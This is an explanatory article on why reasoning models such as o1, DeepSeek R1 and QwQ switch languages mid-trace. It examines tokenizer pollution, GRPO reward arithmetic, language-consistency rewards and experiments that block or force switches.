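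Explicit length penalties have since become common. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models*, a 2025 survey, calls them a primary strategy for making reasoning more efficient. A developer who uses one with a tokenizer that encodes Chinese in fewer tokens could create the conditions for Paul's explanation to apply. The developer could test the explanation by training the same model with and without the penalty and comparing how often each version switches languages per token.

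The French company Mistral used a mild penalty of this type, which applied only as a response neared the maximum length. *Magistral* (2025), its report on its first reasoning model, says that preliminary versions trained without language constraints often mixed English, Chinese and Russian words. The model presumably used Tekken, the tokenizer Serval found in Mistral's other recent models, which takes 40 percent more tokens for Chinese news text than for English. If so, the model used Chinese words even though Chinese takes more tokens.

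### Gambling and pornography in OpenAI's tokenizer

Zhang and colleagues found that the tokenizer GPT-4o, o1 and o3 share has roughly 1,660 tokens of more than two Chinese characters. A panel of experts classed 773 of them, or 46.6 percent, as polluted. Most were phrases from gambling or pornography sites, such as "everyday lottery". The polluted share was 1.0 percent for Qwen's tokenizer and 0.17 percent for DeepSeek's.

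Byte-pair encoding turns any sequence into a token if it occurs often enough, and spam is very repetitive. On one news page in a public web dataset, Zhang and colleagues found the name of a gambling game 67 times, at the top and bottom of otherwise normal text.

The pollution may help explain why Chinese still takes many tokens on OpenAI's tokenizer. Without the polluted tokens, it has about 890 long Chinese tokens for ordinary text, while the percentages imply that DeepSeek's tokenizer has around 10,000. Each long token replaces several short ones, so DeepSeek's models can write common Chinese phrases with fewer tokens.

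It is a poor explanation for the coherent switches, because a model can't make an argument using only lottery slogans. The forum commenter who translated o1's foreign paragraphs thought they made sense in context, and none of the users quoted in the coverage mentioned gambling or pornography.

The polluted tokens are a more plausible cause of stray output. OpenAI's models handle them badly, probably because the phrases were common in pretraining and rare in later training. When asked, o1-mini could repeat 94.3 percent of normal Chinese tokens but only 46.7 percent of polluted ones, and it could explain 85.6 percent of the normal tokens but only 28.9 percent of the polluted ones. Models given one polluted token also tended to produce others, so a run of unrelated advertising phrases in a trace would suggest that these tokens were involved.

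## Did reinforcement learning produce the switching?

Reinforcement learning can change the language in which a model reasons, even if no reward is based on language. DeepSeek saw R1-Zero mix languages after such training, other developers saw the same in their own models, and researchers have since caused it on purpose. But most of the measured switching was from other languages into English, whereas o1's users complained about Chinese in English conversations.

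### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had only been pretrained, without supervised fine-tuning first. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, each training step used 32 questions, and the model wrote 16 traces for each question. The traces differed because the model picked tokens at random. The prompt required separate tags for the reasoning and the answer, and didn't mention language.

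A program then gave each trace the two equally weighted rewards, for accuracy and format. The training procedure made the tokens in a trace more probable if its total reward was above the average for traces answering the same question, and less probable if it was below. DeepSeek ran 10,400 of these steps.

The direction and strength of each change depend on the trace's group-relative advantage:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean(*r*₁, …, *r*ₙ)) / std(*r*₁, …, *r*ₙ)

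Here *r*ᵢ is the total reward of trace *i*, *n* is the number of traces for the question, and std is the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are. Every token in a trace gets the same advantage. The table shows the calculation for an invented group of four traces, with each reward worth 1.

| Trace | Language | Answer | Accuracy reward | Format reward | Total | Advantage |
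|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | English | Correct | 1 | 1 | 2 | +1 |
| 2 | English with a Chinese passage | Correct | 1 | 1 | 2 | +1 |
| 3 | English | Wrong | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 4 | English | Wrong | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The mean is 1.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5. Trace 2 has the same advantage as trace 1, so training reinforces its Chinese passage as strongly as the English around it. If trace 2 had been the only correct one, its advantage would have been 1.73. If all four had been correct, every advantage would have been zero, and the model would have learned nothing from the question.

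The rest of the training objective has no term for language either. One part limits how far a single step can change a token's probability, and another weakly penalizes the model for moving away from a reference copy of itself. A Chinese sentence in an English trace would incur some of this penalty, as would any other text to which the reference copy gives a low probability. But DeepSeek replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so the penalty no longer applied to habits the model had picked up by then.

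### When would switching become more common?

The example shows that training can reinforce a Chinese passage, but this doesn't mean Chinese passages will become more common, because the same rule makes Chinese less probable when a trace containing it reaches a wrong answer. If traces with Chinese are correct exactly as often as purely English ones, the increases and decreases cancel out on average. Training systematically favors Chinese only if traces containing it are correct more often, for example 60 percent of the time compared with 50 percent for purely English traces.

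Chinese could also have spread partly by luck, if a few early successes made it more common, but a theoretical result makes this less likely. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) analyses an idealised model that chooses among several fixed ways of responding. It proves that if two of these are tied for the highest reward, training widens the lead of the one that is already more common. In a model that nearly always reasons about English questions in English, this would favour English over Chinese. The proof describes the average course of training, though, and a real run with 16 traces per question can depart from it.

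Longer traces, such as R1-Zero came to write, also have more places to switch.

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce text that a model already writes occasionally, so in all these cases the model must have sometimes written Chinese before training reinforced it. DeepSeek describes its own training similarly in the supplement to the *Nature* version of *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). It says that the base model had seen so much mathematics, code and worked reasoning in pretraining that it could already produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning then picked out the good ones. Reinforcement learning may have made R1-Zero switch languages more often, but pretraining had already made switching possible.

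### What DeepSeek changed for R1

DeepSeek didn't report how often R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese, or whether it did so more with Chinese questions or English ones. The reinforcement learning data contained only English and Chinese.

For R1, DeepSeek first built several thousand examples, which it calls cold-start data. It collected questions, had R1-Zero write several traces for each, and kept the traces that were readable and had correct answers, using a filter to check for mixed languages. DeepSeek then had DeepSeek-V3, its general chat model, tidy up the traces, instructing it to "Translate the thinking process to the same language as the question." Human annotators rewrote some traces in a conversational style and checked the results. DeepSeek used this data for supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, so R1 had already been trained on examples of reasoning in one language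 when reinforcement learning began.

DeepSeek also added a language consistency reward to the reinforcement learning itself:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the trace

The invented trace about the sum of 1 to 20 has 27 English words and 9 Chinese characters. If each character counts as a word, its language reward is 27/36, or 0.75, while a trace entirely in English would get 1. DeepSeek added the language reward directly to the other rewards.

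If trace 2 in the table has a language reward of 0.75 and the other three have 1, the totals become 3, 2.75, 2 and 2. Trace 1's advantage rises to 1.26 and trace 2's falls to 0.70. Training still reinforces the correct trace with the Chinese passage, but only a little over half as strongly as the correct English one.

The effect is much stronger on easy problems. If all four answers are correct, the traces differ only in their language reward. The totals are 3, 2.75, 3 and 3, and dividing by the small standard deviation turns a difference of 0.25 into an advantage of −1.73 for trace 2 and +0.58 for the others. DeepSeek's reward therefore discourages switching more on problems the model already solves reliably than on problems where only some attempts succeed.

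Later in R1's training, DeepSeek also removed mixed-language traces from about 600,000 reasoning examples used for another round of supervised fine-tuning, and it kept the language reward in a second stage of reinforcement learning. It noted that traces still often mixed languages, particularly when the training questions were in more than one language.

### What did the language reward cost?

DeepSeek wrote that it accepted a slight loss in performance from the language reward because people found the traces easier to read. The evidence comes from a much smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek trained with and without the reward. The share of words in the target language stayed stable with the reward but fell gradually over about 5,000 steps without it. Accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, was comparable in the two runs, but the model trained with the reward did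 slightly worse on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark.

The supplement plots these results as curves and doesn't give exact figures. The language consistency axis runs from 0.86 to 1, so even without the reward, roughly 86 percent or more of the words stayed in the target language.

This experiment is also the best evidence in DeepSeek's own work that reinforcement learning causes switching. The model's traces were consistent at first and became less so during reinforcement learning when nothing rewarded consistency. But DeepSeek didn't say which languages appeared, and a 7-billion-parameter model may not behave like R1. The loss of performance in R1 itself is unknown, because DeepSeek didn't report training the full model both with and without a reward for consistency.

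Mistral used a gentler reward for its reasoning model and said that performance held up. According to *Magistral*, the company translated a tenth of its English problems into six languages and gave a bonus of 0.1 when a classifier assigned the problem, the trace and the answer to the same language. A classifier that names one language for a whole trace will probably still label a long English trace as English if it contains a few Chinese words, so this bonus does little to discourage short switches.

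Developers also weigh language against correctness differently. Under DeepSeek's rewards, a correct answer with a trace wholly in the wrong language scores 2, the same as a wrong answer with a trace in the right language. Mistral's rewards give 1.0 and 0.2 in these two cases, so correctness matters far more. *Think Natively* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) puts language first, giving −1 to any response that uses the wrong language, even if the answer is correct, and 0 to a wrong answer in the right language. Its models reached almost 100 percent language consistency.

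### Switching at each stage of training

Li and colleagues compared related models at different stages of training, using the 500 problems of the MATH500 benchmark in Chinese and in English. The table gives the rates from the published version of their paper.

| Model | Training | Chinese problems with a switch | Average tokens between switches, Chinese problems | English problems with a switch |
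|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Pretraining only | 14.8% | 668 | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Fine-tuning and human ratings added | 8.8% | 1,987 | 0.0% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Reasoning model | 77.4% | 217 | 0.6% |
| QwQ-32B | Reasoning model | 29.2% | 586 | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | Pretraining only | 32.2% | 191 | 4.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Fine-tuning and human ratings added | 8.4% | 3,575 | 0.4% |
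| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning on V3-Base | 10.9% | 7,049 | 0.0% |
| R1 | Several stages, with language reward | 27.1% | 688 | 0.0% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Fine-tuning on R1's outputs | 23.6% | 1,129 | 0.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Fine-tuning on R1's outputs | 21.2% | 1,292 | 0.0% |

In the Qwen family, the switching rate fell after fine-tuning on human-chosen responses, then rose steeply in the first reasoning model. Li and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards was the critical stage. They disregarded DeepSeek-V3-Base's high rate because the model often produced irrelevant text and kept generating past the point where it should have stopped.

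Longer traces account for only a small part of the rise. Li and colleagues prompted the earlier models to reason at length, but Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct averaged only 672 tokens on the Chinese problems, against 1,580 for QwQ-32B-Preview. If the chance of a first switch at each token had stayed the same, the longer traces would have raised the rate from 8.8 percent to about 20 percent, far below the actual 77.4 percent. The same rough calculation gives about 37 percent for the finished QwQ-32B, which averaged 3,420 tokens. Its actual rate was lower, at 29.2 percent, although the traces that switched tended to switch many times.

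The DeepSeek figures fit the conclusion less well. R1-Zero switched languages in 10.9 percent of the Chinese problems, about as often as DeepSeek-V3 would at its own rate if its traces were as long. R1, which DeepSeek trained specifically to mix languages less, switched in 27.1 percent.

Li and colleagues noted that this contradicts DeepSeek's account, and suggested that their method might be the reason. They used greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable token. If a Chinese word has a probability of 10 percent and its English equivalent has 90, greedy decoding never produces the Chinese word, while ordinary sampling produces it one time in ten. R1-Zero could therefore have switched often in DeepSeek's training, where it sampled at random, and seldom in this test. For the same reason, ordinary users may have seen switches on English problems even though the test found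 none.

Counting switches also makes R1-Zero look more consistent than it was. English made up 0.82 percent of the tokens in its Chinese traces, more than double R1's 0.38 percent. R1-Zero may have written a few long English passages, or about four of its 500 traces may have been entirely in English, which would not count as switches. R1's English was scattered in short pieces. A share of 0.38 percent lowers the language reward by only about 0.004, so when some attempts at a problem were correct and others wrong, that reward did almost nothing to discourage an occasional English word.

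### What the comparison can't separate

QwQ-32B-Preview differs from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct in more than reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues acknowledged that reasoning models usually go through additional supervised fine-tuning and called their claim about reinforcement learning preliminary.

Fine-tuning on English reasoning traces could teach a model to switch into English by imitation. Some of QwQ's switches fit this explanation. It wrote "wait a minute", "maybe" and "Final Answer" in otherwise Chinese text, and Li and colleagues thought such phrases might come from fine-tuning data.

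DeepSeek made the distilled models at the bottom of the table by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning traces from an intermediate version of R1, and didn't follow this with reinforcement learning. The distilled models still switched languages in 21 to 24 percent of the Chinese problems, nearly as often as R1. A model can therefore pick up the behaviour by imitating another model's reasoning, even when the developer has filtered out examples that mix languages.

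The larger limitation for explaining the public reports is that the table mostly covers English appearing in Chinese traces. On English problems, QwQ-32B-Preview switched on three of 500 (0.6 percent), and R1 and R1-Zero never switched. Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Think Multilingual, Not Harder*, found a similar pattern in reasoning traces from 17 models in 23 languages. English prompts led to switching so rarely that Lin and Jurgens left them out of their main measurements. Prompts in Arabic, Hindi and Thai often led to reasoning mostly in Chinese, so models don't always drift towards English, but the models in the study rarely used Chinese in response to English.

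### Changing only the reinforcement learning

A better test is to train one model with reinforcement learning alone and check whether its language changes. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025), a revised version of *Cross-lingual Collapse*, reports many such runs. The researchers translated a set of school mathematics problems into five languages and trained three small models on them with GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. The table shows five of the runs, with the "before" figures calculated from the reported changes.

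| Model | Language of the problems | Words in that language, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | Ukrainian | 82.9% → 0.3% | 53.8% → 70.9% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | Ukrainian | 98.8% → 99.3% | 34.8% → 39.7% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | Thai | 87.2% → 8.3% | 36.6% → 68.3% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | Chinese | 92.3% → 92.9% | 62.1% → 63.4% |
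| OLMo 2, 1 billion | Chinese | 75.8% → 0.3% | 25.5% → 59.8% |

In three of these runs, the model's reasoning switched almost completely from the language of the question to English. The Llama model switched within about 150 training steps, and its accuracy jumped at the same time. OLMo 2, trained mostly on English, stopped reasoning in Chinese, while Qwen, trained on far more Chinese, continued to use it.

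The paper's explanation uses the same arithmetic as the four-trace example. The model occasionally writes an English trace for a Ukrainian problem. Because it reasons better in English, these traces succeed more often, so they have positive advantages and the model writes more of them.

Two further results support this explanation. When the researchers made the Llama model's sampling slightly less random during training, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.8, its traces stayed 81 percent Ukrainian. The model presumably wrote too few English traces for training to reinforce. When they trained Qwen on both easy and harder Korean problems, the share of Korean words fell to 14.5 percent, compared with 94.0 percent when they used only the easy ones. The researchers argue that English has a bigger advantage over Korean on harder problems.

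A language consistency reward kept the Llama model's reasoning in Ukrainian, but the model's accuracy improved less than without the reward. This drawback was clearer than the one DeepSeek reported, probably because the Llama model was much weaker in Ukrainian than in English, whereas DeepSeek's models reason well in both Chinese and English.

These experiments show that reinforcement learning alone can change a model's reasoning language. But the models switched to their strongest language, and usually stopped using the original one altogether. If English was o1's strongest language, which is likely though OpenAI hasn't said so, the same process would have kept o1 reasoning in English.

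### Switching out of English

There is some evidence, though less, that reinforcement learning leads models to switch from English into Chinese. Li and colleagues tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 at successive stages of another group's GRPO training. On English problems, 25 percent of its responses mixed languages before this training, 73 percent after 800 steps, and all of them after 1,800.

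The mixed responses also scored higher on average at each of the first four checkpoints, by 0.14 to 0.26. Under the advantage formula, switching can grow only if mixed responses score higher. At step 1,200 the order reversed, with mixed responses averaging 0.555 and the rest 0.611. The percentages are all multiples of 1/64, which suggests 64 responses per checkpoint and only nine without mixing at step 1,200, so the reversal could easily be due to chance. Any one of the earlier gaps could be too, but four in a row in the same direction are more convincing.

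Li and colleagues also appear to have compared both groups of responses with a single overall average at each checkpoint. If the model mixed languages more on easy problems, the mixed responses would score higher even if mixing had no effect. This small model mixed languages in a quarter of its responses before the extra training, which is odd because two larger models distilled from R1 never did so on English problems. Random sampling may explain some of this difference.

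The mixture of English, Chinese and Russian words in Mistral's early models is closer to the o1 reports, because most or all of the training problems were in English. Mistral trained the larger version of Magistral from its existing chat model using only reinforcement learning, without reasoning traces from other models. If it ran the early experiments the same way, the mixing can't have come from imitating R1 or QwQ. Mistral described the mixed text as coherent, but didn't report how often the mixing occurred or compare that rate with the chat model's. It had also adjusted the algorithm so that improbable tokens could gain probability faster, which may have helped rare foreign words become more common.

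*MiMo* (2025), a report on a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes language mixing during reinforcement learning on a base model, as with R1-Zero. Xiaomi added a penalty for mixing languages, but found English in Chinese responses hard to detect because formulas and code contain English words. The penalty didn't fully stop the mixing, and it created a risk that the model would learn to answer everything in English.

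NVIDIA was stricter. According to *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), if a response to an English prompt contained even one non-English token in its trace or answer, NVIDIA set its score 10 points below the lowest score in its batch. It applied this penalty in a stage where a model trained to judge quality scored the responses, so developers have to guard against switching out of English in other kinds of reinforcement learning too.

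Barzdukas and colleagues showed that reinforcement learning can make a model reason entirely in Chinese if Chinese traces earn more reward. They put an artificial label in front of each English multiple-choice question. First they fine-tuned a model so that, on questions with one of the labels, it answered correctly when it reasoned in Chinese and refused to answer when it reasoned in English. They then applied reinforcement learning to those questions, rewarding only correct answers, and the model moved towards Chinese. The researchers had trained the link between Chinese and success into the model, so the experiment doesn't show that such links arise naturally.

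OpenAI also used large-scale reinforcement learning for o1, so the same process could have caused its language switching. But OpenAI hasn't said whether any reward depended on the language of the trace, or what o1 had learned to imitate beforehand. OpenAI could test this explanation by counting foreign words in traces from successive versions of o1 during reinforcement learning. If the count rose from near zero while the rewards stayed the same, reinforcement learning would be the likely cause, whereas a high count at the start would suggest that the switching came from pretraining or fine-tuning.

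## Did models switch because another language helped them solve the problem?

Rohan Paul thought o1 might be switching languages to save tokens, and also because some languages suit certain problems better. In the post that Gizmodo quoted, he wrote that Chinese might lead o1 to "more optimized computation paths" on certain problems.

Raj Mehta, another commentator in the Gizmodo article, wrote that o1 works in a "shared latent space" of abstract concepts that aren't tied to any language. (A latent space is the space of internal numbers a model computes before it picks a token.) If so, the written language could be incidental, since the same thought could come out in English or Chinese. But Mehta also suggested that o1 might reason in whichever language "maps most efficiently to the problem at hand", which is Paul's explanation. Preventing the switch should reduce the number of correct answers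 if Chinese helps solve the problem, but not if the language is incidental.

TechSpot reported the best-language explanation alongside a remark that Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, made to TechCrunch. "The model doesn't know what language is, or that languages are different," Guzdial said, adding that it was "all just text" to the model. If so, we would expect a Chinese word wherever a Chinese token was probable, whether or not it helped solve the problem.

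Even if switching languages can help a model, the model may switch for another reason and benefit by accident. To show that the benefit causes the switching, we would want to see models switch more where it helps and less where it hurts, or see training make switching more common because the traces that contained it succeeded.

### Concepts shared between languages

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) provides good evidence for part of Mehta's idea. When researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in several languages, the same internal patterns of activity, called features, represented smallness and oppositeness each time. These activated a feature for largeness, which the model then translated into the language of the question. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Haiku as in a smaller model.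 However, Anthropic claimed only that Claude "sometimes" works this way, and giving a one-word answer is much simpler than producing a long reasoning trace.

The output language also seems to depend heavily on the model's last layers. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports that altering a small set of features there changed a model's output language. But the shared space isn't neutral between languages. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) found that interventions on a model's internal state worked better when they used English text, even when the model was writing in another language.

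Shared concepts explain how a trace can change language and still follow the same argument, as when DeepSeek's preview model used a Chinese phrase where the English one belonged. They don't explain why the model switched at that word, or why it switched at all.

Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *SASFT*, studied five Gemma, Llama and Qwen models and found features in each that respond almost only to Chinese text. The Chinese feature's value rose over the tokens before a model switched to Chinese in a response that should have had none. Subtracting the feature at the last token before the switch made switching less common, while subtracting the English feature had little effect. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes the same rise.

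Guzdial's remark is wrong if taken literally, because models do represent Chinese as something distinct. But these results don't suggest that a model considers whether Chinese would be useful, only that Chinese tokens become more probable when a number inside the model rises.

Deng and colleagues also trained models to keep the unwanted feature low. Switching fell by more than half in most cases, and scores on six multilingual benchmarks held steady or improved. This is weak evidence that the switches weren't useful, because most of the responses weren't reasoning traces and very few of them switched to begin with. In one comparison, the share of a small Gemma model's responses that switched to Chinese fell from 0.68 to 0.32 percent. Even if every lost switch had been essential to a correct answer, accuracy would have dropped by less than 0.4 percentage points.

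### Blocking English in QwQ's Chinese reasoning

Li and colleagues tested directly whether switching helps. They were partly following up a hint from DeepSeek, which had accepted a slight loss of performance when it rewarded R1 for keeping to one language. They ran QwQ-32B-Preview with constrained decoding, which sets the probability of every token in the unwanted language to zero at each step, except in formulas.

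On the Chinese version of MATH500, QwQ normally got 90.6 percent of the problems right. When it could write only Chinese, its accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points, a net loss of 28 problems out of 500. A drop that large is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.0017).

The questions were in Chinese, so this result is about the benefit of switching into English. We can learn almost nothing from the experiment about the switches o1's users reported, because QwQ switched so rarely on English problems that there were hardly any switches to block.

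The drop may also overstate how much English helped because, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, the constraint could reduce accuracy by itself. Suppose QwQ is about to write "wait a minute" in a Chinese trace, a phrase it often uses before checking a step. With English blocked, it has to use its next choice, which may be a Chinese phrase it has seldom used that way. It might then skip the check, and the rest of the trace would build on text it wouldn't normally have written. A useful control would be to block some of the model's preferred Chinese words instead, equally often, and measure how far accuracy falls.

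Restricting QwQ to Chinese had the opposite effect on Gaokao Cloze, a set of 118 fill-in-the-blank problems from China's college entrance exam, where it raised accuracy. So the restriction doesn't always do much harm, which makes the MATH500 result more credible as evidence that English helped. But the Gaokao result also means that QwQ was switching into English on problems where this made it less accurate.

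Li and colleagues' explanation is that QwQ reasons better in Chinese on these problems, which probably appear mostly in Chinese in its training data, but still follows a strategy that helps elsewhere. That fits a habit that training rewarded on average, but not Paul and Mehta's suggestion that the model picks the best language for each problem.

### Which switches made a difference?

Blocking a whole language shows only the total effect of all the switches in a trace. Li and colleagues also tested switches one at a time. Where QwQ had switched, they blocked the switch and let the model finish. At some other points, where both languages were fairly probable, they forced a switch that the model hadn't made. They counted a switch as helpful if the answer was correct only with it, and harmful if the answer was correct only without it. The table combines their counts for training and testing.

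| Problem set | Points tested | No effect on the answer | Helpful | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 11,986 | 84.6% | 10.5% | 4.9% |
| Gaokao Cloze | 2,670 | 75.7% | 14.3% | 10.0% |

Most switches didn't affect whether the answer was right, as we would expect if the language were usually incidental. Among the rest, helpful switches outnumbered harmful ones by about two to one on MATH500. If changing a word just sent the model down a different path at random, the two numbers should be closer. But MATH500 has only 500 problems, with about 24 points each, so a few difficult problems could account for much of the difference. On Gaokao, helpful switches were also more common than harmful ones, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier result that blocking English altogether improved accuracy.

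Li and colleagues then trained a probe, a small neural network that uses QwQ's internal activity at a possible switching point to predict whether a switch there would help. As QwQ wrote, their program blocked switches that the probe classed as harmful and forced switches where the probe predicted they would help.

With this guidance, accuracy rose by 1.62 percentage points on MATH500 and 2.92 on Gaokao Cloze, averaged over five random training-test splits. These gains are small. Each test set held a fifth of the problems, or about 24 for Gaokao Cloze, so 2.92 points is less than one extra correct answer per test. On AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, guidance from a probe trained on the Gaokao problems raised accuracy by 3.33 points, or one problem.

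If the gains are real, they show that well-placed switches can help and that QwQ's own switches were not especially well placed. About two-thirds of the probe's interventions on the Gaokao problems favoured English, although Chinese was the stronger language there overall, so the probe wasn't always choosing the stronger language.

It is harder to say why a particular switch helped. In one example, the probe changed the Chinese word for "elegant" to English in a sentence about looking for a more elegant method. Li and colleagues suggest that calling a solution elegant can sound immodest in Chinese. That may be the reason, but the problem was about tangents of angles, and changing any word can alter all the reasoning that follows.

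They conclude that language mixing is a "deliberate strategy". The experiments support the weaker claim that switching into English sometimes helped QwQ with questions in Chinese. Reinforcement learning could have made switching a habit because it helped, without the model deliberating about it.

### Do models switch more on hard problems?

Wang and colleagues studied language mixing across 15 languages, seven difficulty levels and 18 subjects. Mixing increased with difficulty and was more common in science subjects. Mixing was most common when the question was in neither English nor Chinese.

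On their entropy measure, a ten-line trace with nine lines in Hindi and one in English scores 0.33. A trace with five lines in each language scores 0.69, the maximum for two languages. A trace entirely in one language scores zero, even if the question was in another, so the measure can miss a complete change of language.

The best-language explanation predicts more mixing on harder problems, if models turn to another language when a problem is difficult for them. But harder problems also lead to longer traces, which have more places to switch, as *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) points out. Trace length can affect even an entropy score. If every line has the same 5 percent chance of being in a second language, the average score is about 0.15 for ten-line traces and 0.19 for hundred-line ones.

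Response length probably doesn't fully explain the switching. Li and colleagues found that QwQ's longer responses to Chinese problems had slightly more switches per token and a larger share of English. But the switches weren't necessarily useful. When QwQ ran into trouble and switched to English permanently, it often still failed to reach the right answer. A model whose reasoning has gone wrong may write less predictable text in general, including more foreign words. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex likewise used more non-English words when its reasoning had broken down into repetitive loops.

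The pattern across subjects is ambiguous too. Scientific terms are often more common in English than in other languages, so a model may write the English term simply because it has seen it more often.

### Forcing a different script

Wang and colleagues also controlled which script models reasoned in by blocking tokens from other scripts. Accuracy improved notably when they forced models to reason in Latin script or Han script, the characters used for Chinese. A model can therefore be more accurate on a question asked in Hindi or Arabic if it reasons in another language.

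But the improvement from forced switching suggests that the models had been staying in weaker languages when a stronger one was available. If they had already switched whenever it helped, forcing them to switch would have gained little. Like the Gaokao result, this counts against the idea that models pick the best language for each problem, though here they switched too little.

Wang and colleagues attribute the switching to "latent processing preferences". They found that the mix of scripts in the written traces closely matched the mix in the models' internal layers. This fits the Llama model whose intermediate layers favoured Latin script even on Hindi puzzles. However, the logit lens can only show a computation as a token. A concept that belongs to no language would still appear as an English word if that were the nearest match, so the result doesn't prove the model was reasoning in English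 internally.

A model trained mostly on English might prefer English on every problem, including those it could solve better in another language.

### Quoting the question

Some foreign text in traces has a much simpler explanation. *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* (Yong et al., 2025) studied s1, a family of Qwen models fine-tuned on 1,000 English reasoning traces from R1. The original Qwen models answered in the language of the question, but s1 reasoned mainly in English regardless. For questions in Japanese, Russian, Thai and Chinese, at least 92.5 percent of its sentences were entirely in English.

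When s1 did mix languages, it mostly copied a phrase from the question and then worked out its meaning in English, a pattern Yong and colleagues call "quote-and-think". In one Japanese question, a robe needs two rolls of blue fibre and half as much white fibre, and the task is to find the total. The model quoted the Japanese phrase about the white fibre, reasoned that "half" referred to the blue, and reached the correct total of three. It also made up a different Japanese wording and noted that this would have changed the meaning.

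The foreign words are clearly useful here because the answer depends on the exact wording. Yong and colleagues trace the habit of quoting to s1's training examples, in which the model quoted English questions before reasoning about them. When the question is in Japanese, the same habit leads s1 to quote Japanese.

Lin and Jurgens found the same pattern in a wider range of models, which often quoted the question or translated parts of it into a language they handled better. In their comparison of more than 80,000 responses to non-English questions, the odds of a correct answer were nearly twice as high when the model reasoned mainly in English as when it reasoned mainly in the language of the question. Switching with accurate word choices was associated with correct answers, while very frequent switching was associated with wrong ones. In an earlier set of about 7,000 responses, how often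 models switched was not significantly linked to accuracy.

Other comparisons give conflicting results on whether language mixing is associated with success. *x1* (2026) reports slightly larger gains on mathematics problems where its model mixed languages more than its base model did. According to Li and colleagues, *Logic-RL* (2025), a reinforcement learning study, found that mixing harmed reasoning, but it used only one small model and one type of logic puzzle. These correlations can't show whether switching affected the answer or the problem's difficulty affected both.

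Quote-and-think can't explain Chinese in o1's reasoning when the whole conversation was in English, because there was nothing in Chinese to quote.

### Would Chinese help with a question in English?

Yong and colleagues also gave a 14-billion-parameter s1 model 250 school mathematics problems, translated into 11 languages, and forced it to reason in each of those languages. The table shows its accuracy for some combinations of question language and reasoning language.

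| Language of the question | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in Chinese | Best reasoning language |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 94.4% | 96.8% | Chinese (96.8%) |
| Chinese | 89.6% | 89.2% | Russian (90.8%) |
| Thai | 89.2% | 88.8% | French (91.2%) |
| Swahili | 59.6% | 52.0% | English (59.6%) |
| Average of all 11 | 84.4% | 82.2% | English (84.4%) |

The top row gives Paul only weak support. On English questions, the model did best when it reasoned in Chinese, but its lead over English was only six problems out of 250, and the best of 11 languages will usually look good partly by luck. Russian did best in the next row, and there is no obvious reason for it to suit Chinese school mathematics, so it would be a mistake to read too much into such gaps. When Yong and colleagues let the model choose, it reasoned in English, so it didn't use any advantage Chinese might have given it.

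R1, a stronger model, didn't gain accuracy from reasoning in Chinese either, on the easiest or the hardest of Ahuja and colleagues' problem sets. Accuracy differs much more between languages when the model is weak in one of them. Forcing the largest s1 model to reason in the language of the question reduced its accuracy by 7.4 percentage points in languages such as Swahili and Telugu, but by 0.7 points in well-resourced languages, including Chinese. A model can therefore gain much more accuracy by switching out of Swahili than by switching out of English.

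The few published examples of Chinese in answers to English questions also don't look like switches that helped solve the problem. In one, QwQ switched to Chinese after it had already found the answer, so the Chinese can't have helped it find that answer. The problem was to convert 56 "Drinkets" into "Trinkets", two invented currencies. QwQ worked out in English that the answer was 6, wrote in Chinese, "The consistent result is 6 Trinkets", and then returned to English to say that this was a safe conclusion.

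*Logic-RL* describes something similar in a model solving puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The model sometimes added a line of Chinese to its English reasoning, and the paper speculates that this might be a "hidden fallback". But the example it gives begins with the Chinese for "to sum up" and lists which characters are knights and which are knaves. A model seems unlikely to need a fallback when it is stating its conclusion.

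Two examples can't rule out that other switches were useful. One user described seeing a whole paragraph of Chinese in o1's reasoning, which could have contributed more to the solution than a closing sentence. But the best-language explanation can be right about o1 only if o1 was better at some English questions when it reasoned in Chinese. No experiment has clearly shown such an advantage in the models that outsiders could test, and only OpenAI could have tested o1 for it by blocking the Chinese tokens in its reasoning.

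## Has any developer traced a language switch to its cause?

Anthropic and OpenAI have each traced language switches to a likely cause, though not in o1. Anthropic found faulty training examples that probably explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered some English messages in Russian and other languages. OpenAI traced switches in the answers of gpt-5-codex, a programming model, to a software bug.

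### The message about vodka

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) reports that earlier versions of the model switched from English into Russian, Spanish, Arabic and other languages "in some environments", although the prompts were entirely in English. Anthropic gave no rate.

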